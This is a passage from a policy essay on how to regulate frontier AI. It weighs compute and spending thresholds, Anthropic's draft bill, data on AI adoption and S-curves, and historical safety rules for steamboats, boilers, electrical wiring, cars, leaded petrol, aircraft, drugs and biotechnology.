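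Amodei runs a company that would have to obey these rules and might also profit from them. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry shapes to serve itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that the plan would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but that it would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses are adopting.

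Fixed costs do favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer that spends $2 billion on research would pay an extra 1%, while a start-up that spends $40 million would pay an extra 50%. A high threshold would address much of this objection and Perault's similar one. But it would also exclude the smaller models that worry some safety advocates, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

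Other critics accuse Anthropic of asking for too little. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill put business interests above safety and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill. Its head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft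 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

A company can benefit from rules that burden its smaller rivals or from rules too weak to constrain anyone. Its support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that a particular bill is good. The bill's details matter more, starting with whom it covers.

### Problems with counting training computation

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the case for frontier rules but reject compute thresholds as the trigger. Their main example is OpenAI's September 2024 release of o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

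Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini fell below the threshold. Research from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, suggested that it had about 100 billion parameters, though the figure may be wrong. The standard approximation then shows how much text OpenAI would have needed to reach the threshold:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 170 trillion tokens, or 11 times the amount in the example of the AI scribe's model.

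A model such as o1 also does better when it reasons for longer, but the threshold doesn't count the computation this takes. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, it uses a hundred times as much computation on the question, but the amount used to train it stays the same.

Even the total computation used to train a model is hard to define. Developers use models to generate synthetic data, artificial text on which they train other models. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training and another 2 × 10^25 on generating the data. The model crosses a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts the operations spent on the data. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If two states decided differently, the same model could be a frontier model in only one of them. Developers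 would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them to check whether they had.

Developers can also divide a task among many small models that work in parallel. Dozens of small agents may be as dangerous together as one large model, but a threshold based on how each model was trained can miss them because it doesn't measure how many copies are running or how they cooperate. As computation gets cheaper, any fixed threshold will also cover more and more ordinary models, which may be harmless.

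A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would discourage developers from testing, since a company that ran no tests would find nothing that brought it under the law.

Compute thresholds are still useful as a first filter. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, so an agency can act before a dangerous model exists. Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute as an initial way to identify frontier models and expected later definitions to account for better data and algorithms. The o1-mini example is also a much weaker objection under a combined design, in which one model above the threshold brings the whole company, including its small models, under the law.

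### Whom a $1 billion rule would miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation. In their sample text, the $1 billion threshold applies to a developer's spending in the previous calendar year or its planned spending in the current one. They would also consider a test that counts only spending on computation.

One argument for regulating frontier developers rests on a comparison between banks and drug companies. Governments regulate medicines mainly product by product, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of anything its maker does. A bank's failings can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. A developer that runs a model on its own computers resembles the bank, since it can change the model or let its security lapse at any time. The comparison works less well for open-weight models, which the developer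 no longer controls.

Supervising the company also avoids the question of when an altered model becomes a new one. Developers constantly retrain models and connect them to other software, so a duty to report on each new model would require a legal definition of "new". Instead, a company could report at regular intervals any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report big decisions in between. Stricter versions might require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or continuous inspection, as at nuclear power plants.

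The rule would miss several kinds of developer and user. A company that spends $400 million a year, including $100 million on one large training run, would fall below the threshold. So would an integrator that adapts someone else's open-weight model and a criminal who removes such a model's safeguards. The Stanford team's imitation of ChatGPT cost less than a millionth of the threshold. The rule also covers only general-purpose AI. When researchers asked a specialised drug-discovery program to look for poisons, it identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such programs to other laws, as do Anderljung and colleagues.

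The sample text doesn't exempt foreign developers, but an American agency might be unable to check the accounts of one with no American business. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a model that used o1's approach about four months after OpenAI released o1.

Evasion is probably a smaller problem. A developer might divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spent $1 billion, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, this would also be easy to notice.

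Which developers a rule misses depends on what it measures. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked draft had a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. A revenue test can miss a company that spends billions on research before it sells anything, but a test of research spending would catch it.

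Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible if the purpose is to identify the frontier, but cheaper training would undermine either threshold if the purpose is to cover every developer of a model that could help make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread well beyond the largest companies, and say they do not have a very good answer for the models behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but would still supervise the frontier companies.

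### Factual disputes between the two camps

Part of the disagreement with use-based regulation is about values, such as how much precaution a free society should accept. Much of the rest depends on facts:

- How fast does AI spread through the economy, and do attackers adopt it much sooner than the organisations they attack?
- How much serious harm begins inside a developer, before any customer has the model?
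- Can developers find and repair dangerous flaws more cheaply than the companies that build on their models or use them?
- How long does it take other developers, including those who publish open-weight models, to match a frontier model?
- Can AI systems take over enough AI research to make capabilities grow faster than governments and deployers can respond?

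## How fast AI is spreading, compared with earlier technologies

Supporters of use-based regulation often assume that regulators will have time to watch the first adopters of AI, learn what goes wrong and write rules before the technology reaches most people. Regulators can do this if hospitals, banks and employers take decades to adopt AI, but the rules may come too late if adoption takes two or three years.

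### Factories that had to be rebuilt

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to spread. Their main precedent is electricity, a general-purpose technology, which is one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years afterward, according to the economic historian Paul David, whose work they cite.

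David and Wright (1999) explain the delay in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In a factory designed for steam or water power, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors mostly attached them to sections of the old shafting, so each motor drove a group of machines. They kept the building, the layout and the work routines because it didn't pay to replace a plant that still worked. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914–1917, when large regional power stations began to replace the generators inside individual factories.

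In the 1920s firms built new plants in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Engineers could alter one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital it used. In the 1920s it grew more than 5% a year faster, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

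David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to both electricity and a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so firms had reason to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer. Because the two causes acted together, it is hard to use electricity to predict when AI will raise productivity.

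Productivity is a poor guide to when a regulator should act, because people are exposed to a technology's dangers from first use, which can come decades before the economic benefit. A hospital that adds an AI scribe to its existing appointments may gain little until it reorganises its work, much like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to an old shaft. But a false note can injure a patient even if the scribe saves no time, just as bad wiring could start a fire in a factory that had gained nothing from electricity.

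### Two centuries of adoption lags

Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They inferred adoption dates from how each country's usage grew over time. Usage rises steeply soon after adoption and then levels off, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably adopted late. Their 2008 draft dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method produced precise and plausible dates for about two thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs.

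Countries' adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries, by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology appeared. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies. It estimates an average lag of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. However, the 4G figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, including people who don't use it. Some recent technologies have spread slowly, with average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

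By this measure AI's lag may be close to zero, since a company can offer a chatbot in many countries at once. But a country can adopt a technology quickly and still use it little. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been adopting technologies sooner after rich ones did, but had fallen further behind in how widely they used them.

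Slow diffusion also has an economic downside. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that countries gain a lasting economic advantage by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, more than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it trained many mechanical engineers and used new manufacturing methods across many industries. If the same is true of AI, rules that discourage thousands of hospitals and banks from adopting it could do more economic harm than rules that delay a few developers by some months. Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, though, and an AI that sped up its own development might give the country that invented it an advantage that steam engines and computers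 did not.

### The arithmetic of an S-curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Economists have described this with an S-shaped curve since Zvi Griliches fitted one to American farmers' adoption of hybrid maize in 1957. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is the date, t0 is the date when half of the possible users have adopted, and r is the speed. Rearranging the formula gives a quantity that grows in a straight line:

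ln(share / (1 − share)) = r(t − t0)

The left-hand side is about −2.2 when the share is 10% and about 2.2 when it is 90%, so the share takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Suppose adoption grows from 10% to 20% in one year. The left-hand side rises from −2.20 to −1.39, so r is about 0.81, and growth from 10% to 90% takes roughly 5.4 years. A technology used by only 20% of firms could therefore reach 90% of firms in about four more years.

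This calculation assumes that everyone eventually adopts a technology, which often doesn't happen. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that the first industrial robot was put into use in 1961, yet only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots sixty years later. Fink and colleagues give a more general formula, in which a ceiling on adoption replaces the 1 at the top of the fraction. The curve also describes only how many people or firms use a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic pattern disappeared when they took account of how much each adopter used the technology.

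### What the surveys of American firms count

The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), the sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel answers every 12 weeks for a year.

Until November 2025, the question asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", which left out a shop that used AI only to write advertisements. The bureau then changed it to ask about any business function. Goldschlag reports AI use of 10% under the old wording in September and 17.3% under the new wording in November, but most of that increase probably came from the change in wording.

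*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because the firms that used AI were larger on average. It counts everyone who works at those firms, including people who don't use AI themselves.

Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. Workers mainly used generative AI for writing, analysing documents and finding information. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, and 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while the business itself used it at 18%. Some of the workers' use happened without any formal decision by the firm. A rule that applies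 when an organisation deploys AI could fail to cover this use, because the organisation may not know about it.

The share has risen since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026. The bureau then changed the question again because an executive order had told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The new question mentions the old name and gives different examples. The first result under this wording was 24.2%, and the next, for the two weeks to November 1, was 25.0%. Willison calculates that, across the six surveys before the change, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

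The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which gives a growth rate, r, of about 0.50. At that rate, adoption would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%, and would reach 90% in 2033. But if only half of all firms will ever use AI, the same figures put adoption near its midpoint already. It would reach 45% around the start of 2030 and then almost stop growing. The data so far fit both projections. The ceiling on adoption may be high because ordinary office software increasingly contains AI, though owners might not think to report it.

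Regulators can also use firms' stated plans. At the turn of the year, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the actual figure in July was just under that. Earlier forecasts were less accurate. According to TechInformed (2026), which describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The survey gives expected use by industry, which can give regulators some warning of where adoption is about to rise, although the figures for single industries are noisy.

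Other sources show much higher adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses in spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, paid for an AI product in September 2026, though Ramp's customers may not be typical. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Given David and Wright's history, we would expect this of firms that have bought a new technology but not yet reorganised around it.

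### Individuals and agents

People have taken up AI faster than firms have. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* shows that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. Outside work, the share of adults who used it rose from 36% to 50%. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that people in a June 2025 Census survey most often used AI to look for information. Only 4.5%, or about 12 million people, said they had used it instead of hiring someone.

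Agents are spreading mainly through large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

The S-curve formula puts these changes on one scale. Each row below uses only two observations and assumes that everyone eventually adopts.

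| What spread in the United States | Change | Years from 10% to 90% at that speed | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity as a share of factory power | About 50% to 80%, 1919–1929 | 32 | David and Wright |
| Workers using a computer at work | 24.6% to 49.8%, 1984–1997 | 51 | Goldschlag |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 33% to 41%, August 2024–November 2025 | 16 | Federal Reserve |
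| Firms using AI in any function | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025–October 2026 | 9 | Kent Applied |
| Hospitals using generative AI | 32% to 77%, 2024–2025 | 2 | Richwine and colleagues |

The two rows on workers are the most comparable, and they suggest that generative AI is spreading about three times as fast as computers did. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons because personal computers were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot cheaply, and because the comparisons count occasional use the same as constant use. A study they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The row on electricity measures how much of the work the new technology did, so it is closer to the working-hours figure than to the other AI figures in the table.

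The last row conflicts with their prediction that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are serious. In earlier research, they looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals adopted generative AI much faster. One explanation is that hospitals mostly chose tasks such as note-writing, where a clinician checks the result, and left diagnosis for later. But an error in a note can still lead to the wrong treatment, so the speed of adoption is still evidence against the prediction.

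Regulation causes some of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the supervision of medical devices as one reason AI spreads slowly in dangerous work. If a government relaxed such rules because adoption was slow, it would remove one cause of the delay.

### Whether agents will remove the delay

A factory owner who wanted an electric motor on every machine had to pay for a new building. Adopting a capable AI agent might not require anything comparable, because the agent could operate the programs a firm already has, write software to connect them and learn the firm's routines from its documents. If agents can do the reorganisation themselves, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

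Some evidence supports this view. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. That removes the slow step of finding and paying a supplier. But if agents generally made up for a lack of in-house expertise, small organisations should benefit most, and the survey found no growth in their use of agents.

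The Census figures are ambiguous. At twelve-week intervals from mid-November 2025, the share of firms using AI was 17.3%, 17.5%, 19.5%, 21.8% and, just after the October rewording, 24.2%. Growth has picked up, but adoption that follows an S-curve would also speed up at this stage. The figures also count firms that use any AI at all, so they would not reflect the change if a firm replaced its chatbot with agents that do far more of the work.

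Experts have expected a long delay between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that labour would be fully automated only in 2116. The 69-year gap is weak evidence, because the second date had moved 48 years closer since the previous survey, and changes in wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. The report adds that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier companies, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. If they are right, institutions would have to do much of their preparation faster or might be too late.

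AI agents could plausibly remove the large costs of installing software and training staff. But agents alone can't settle who is liable for a mistake or persuade a bank to let software move customers' money. Those barriers depend on law and trust, and a government or a firm can decide to keep them. If a competitor drops them, others may feel pressure to follow, so the delay in adoption is most likely to last where a rule applies to everyone.

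### What an average leaves out

A hospital regulator could not rely on a national average of nine years. In Britain, official advice on whether a summarising scribe is a medical device took about fifteen months to change. At the pace of American hospitals, adoption would rise from 10% to about 56% in that time. Sector averages can also mislead. Kent Applied puts AI use at 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses in early October, but that category includes child care, and nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. Regulators of nursing homes may therefore have years to learn from hospitals' mistakes.

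Misuse can involve very few people, and criminals can skip the slow stages of adoption that organisations go through. Half of American adults is roughly 130 million people. If one in 100,000 of them used AI to commit serious fraud, there would be 1,300 offenders, too few to noticeably change the adoption figures. Adoption surveys also don't measure how soon other developers can match a frontier model, which affects how many people could misuse its abilities.

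Developers can be the fastest adopters, because they can use their own models before release. If a model helped build its successor, it could matter a great deal, but the Census Bureau would still count its developer as one firm among more than a million.

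## Where earlier technologies did harm, and where rules reduced it

Steam, electricity and cars injured people long before most of the economy had adopted them. Governments placed legal duties on operators, manufacturers and suppliers of materials, and some accident records are good enough to show which duties reduced harm.

### Two steamboat laws

Boilers on American steamboats sometimes burst and killed passengers and crew. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws had almost no effect because each applied only to travel within one state.

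Congress passed the first federal safety law for steamboats in 1838, the year the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the law required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria for passing or failing one. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the work, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

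A second Act, in 1852, created a government-funded inspection service. Inspectors tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The Act capped working pressure and required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it. It also required an adequate water supply, iron plates stamped with their quality, and licences for engineers and pilots. It therefore placed duties on both the makers of the iron and the crews who ran the boats.

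The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Steamboats were already getting safer before 1838, as craftsmen improved boilers and owners learned to run them. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act, but they did find one from the 1852 Act. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile averaged 63% below the level expected from the earlier trend.

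A new pump may explain part of that gain. Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Pumps that kept working at the dock came into wide use just before 1852. However, Langlois and colleagues found no similar break in the figures when they tested 1848 and 1850 instead.

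Anyone who judged the steamboat law by its first year would have been far too optimistic. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a promoter of the Act boasted that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in seven months. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions on the western rivers killed about 240 people in 1852, 10 in 1853 and 114 in 1854. In 1865, three boilers on the *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,500 people died in what is still the country's worst maritime disaster.

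### The same danger on land

The 1852 Act was a use-based rule. It covered boilers on passenger steamboats, but a factory could run a boiler without federal inspection. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. Many users had raised the pressure to get more work out of their boilers. In the early 1900s, boiler explosions still killed 400 to 500 people a year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

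In 1905 a boiler exploded in Brockton, Massachusetts, destroying a shoe factory and killing 58 people. Massachusetts adopted rules on boiler design, and in 1914 ASME produced a general code for building boilers and setting their maximum pressure. Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits, and one Philadelphia engineer condemned "state control of boiler design". Forty-nine states have since written parts of the code into law. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code outstanding, though it is judging its own work, and better steel would have prevented some explosions anyway.

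Steamboat passengers thus had federal protection about six decades before the code set common standards for factory boilers. Railways got a separate federal inspectorate, and *Running Out of Steam* (Aldrich, 2007) found that the inspectors' work sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s. Regulating one sector at a time let inspectors learn the particular machines, but it left people in other sectors exposed to a danger that engineers already understood until someone made regulating it there a priority.

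### Insurers and electric wiring

Early electrical wiring caused fires and shocks, and fire insurers paid for much of the damage. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with insurers' support. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which Lorica recommends as a model for testing AI. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on the National Electrical Code, which tells electricians how to wire a building safely. Cities and states then gave the code legal force.

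Power companies had to keep their own lines safe, but they weren't expected to prevent every fire started by a faulty lamp. Safety duties fell mainly on appliance makers and wiring installers. This is the best precedent for regulating a general-purpose technology downstream, although the effect of the rules is hard to measure because materials, insurance terms and building practice improved at the same time. Factories also took decades to reorganise around electric motors, which gave the electrical code's writers time to revise it while much of the country still had no power.

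The insurers' laboratory had a better incentive than the steamboat inspectors of 1838. An inspector who passed a bad boiler still collected $5, whereas insurers lost money if their laboratory approved a dangerous product and a building burned down.

### Cars after 1966

In 1921, 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The rate fell to 4.9 in 1961 but rose to 5.5 in 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for vehicles and roads. Manufacturers then fitted head rests, seat belts and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, and road builders added guardrails and poles that break away on impact, according to CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*.

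The rate was 1.19 in 2024. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. These figures alone don't show that the law worked, because the rate fell faster between 1921 and 1966, by an average of 3.2% a year, than between 1966 and 2024, when it fell by 2.6% a year. As with the steamboats, a regulator could easily take credit for a decline that had already begun.

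Kahane, who worked at NHTSA, the agency that sets the standards, tries to isolate the effect of vehicle design in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. He starts from the deaths that occurred and removes one safety feature at a time. Suppose 1,000 drivers would have died in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut the number by 12.1%, to 879. Seat belts cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane adds up such estimates for all types of crash and concludes that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, with very little effect before the federal standards.

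The fastest increase came when states began to regulate drivers. Federal law had required belts in new cars since 1968, but only about 11% of people wore them in 1981. States began making belt use compulsory in 1984, and by 1997 use had reached 68%. Kahane's estimate of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988. Unlike a steering column, a belt protects people only if they fasten it. The AI scribe's review screen is more like the belt, since it prevents errors only if clinicians read the draft.

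### Whether safer cars make drivers careless

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that safety rules partly undo their own benefits, because some drivers go faster or pay less attention when belts and stronger cars make a crash less dangerous. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* found evidence broadly consistent with more risk-taking since regulation began. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises Peltzman's most troubling conclusion, that additional deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

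Later studies mostly disagree about how much riskier driving offsets the benefits of safety rules. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), however, found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early air bags and antilock brakes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes to Formula One cars between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers, though, gain far more from extra speed than commuters do.

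American pedestrian deaths per capita fell by 41% from 1975 to 1997. This decline is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting transfer of danger to pedestrians, although better pavements and less walking may explain some of it. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the original study was "a primitive piece of work", but that critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

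The dispute has revived, and Maheshri and Winston (2026) object in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that evidence like Kahane's comes from crash tests and police reports, which leave out drivers who avoided a crash. Studies using such evidence find that belts cut deaths by 40–60%, while studies comparing whole states before and after belt laws find reductions of around 10%. Maheshri and Winston think the lower figure is more plausible, partly because belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2%.

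But Americans drove 18% more miles in 2023 than in 2000, and the death rate per mile fell by about 18%. If a belt halves the wearer's risk of dying, the rise in belt use would by itself have reduced the average risk to people in cars by about 17%:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.54 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.83

The national figures therefore fit the higher estimate too, although air bags and better brakes probably also contributed to the fall. Maheshri and Winston's objection to the crash data still applies, and it matters for AI because testing a product on its own can't show how people will behave once they trust it. A clinician, for example, might read an AI scribe's drafts less carefully once they improve.

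### Lead, aircraft and medicines

Leaded petrol is the clearest case for control at the source, because drivers could not prevent its harm by driving carefully. In the 1920s refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, but most of the harm came later and less noticeably, from exhaust fumes in the street.

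American regulators ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages from the 1970s, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. National health surveys found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder over the same period, so the reduction of lead in petrol doesn't explain the whole fall. Rules for petrol stations were less successful. Leaded fuel ruined the exhaust-cleaning equipment in new cars, and stations were barred from selling it for those cars, but many drivers used it anyway because it was cheaper.

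Lead in fuel harms people no matter who burns it or why, so refiners don't need to know where drivers are going. Whether a persuasive email does harm can depend on its purpose, so the maker of a language model often needs to know why a user wants one.

Aircraft regulation covers both design and use. Since the 1920s, American manufacturers have needed a type certificate, an official approval of the design, before selling an aircraft for ordinary passenger service. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate, pilots need licences, and airlines need permission to operate. PBS reports that US airlines had 48 crashes in 1998, in which one person died. That record reflects the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of type certification. Certification also failed to prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The regulator had approved the design and left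 much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked. Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 requirement had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without improving their average quality.

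Drug approval is an inexact precedent for licensing frontier models, though people who want governments to license them often cite it. The regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, on evidence from patients who have them, and doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions on their own responsibility. This is closer to the MHRA's treatment of AI scribes, which depends on what the product is for, than to a licence for a model with no stated purpose.

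### Regulating the organism or the technique

In the 1980s American officials had to decide whether to regulate genetic engineering itself or the products that companies made with it, a choice very close to the one about AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) regulated the products. The government judged existing laws adequate, apart from some gaps concerning microbes, and divided the work among agencies that knew each field. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took new pesticides, the Department of Agriculture took plants and animal vaccines, and the Food and Drug Administration took foods and medicines. The framework was meant to end confusion about which agency was responsible for what. *Modified Rules for Modified Bugs* (Marchant, 1988) notes that its main concern was the deliberate release of engineered organisms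 into the environment.

An industry association welcomed the framework in The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*, while a critic called the rules rubber stamps. The agencies' definitions concentrated on pathogens and on "intergeneric" organisms, which combine genetic material from different genera. Hoffmann (2013) explains that these definitions remained controversial because some organisms fell into neither category and escaped scrutiny entirely. Any trigger for regulatory scrutiny, including a compute threshold for AI models, has the same problem.

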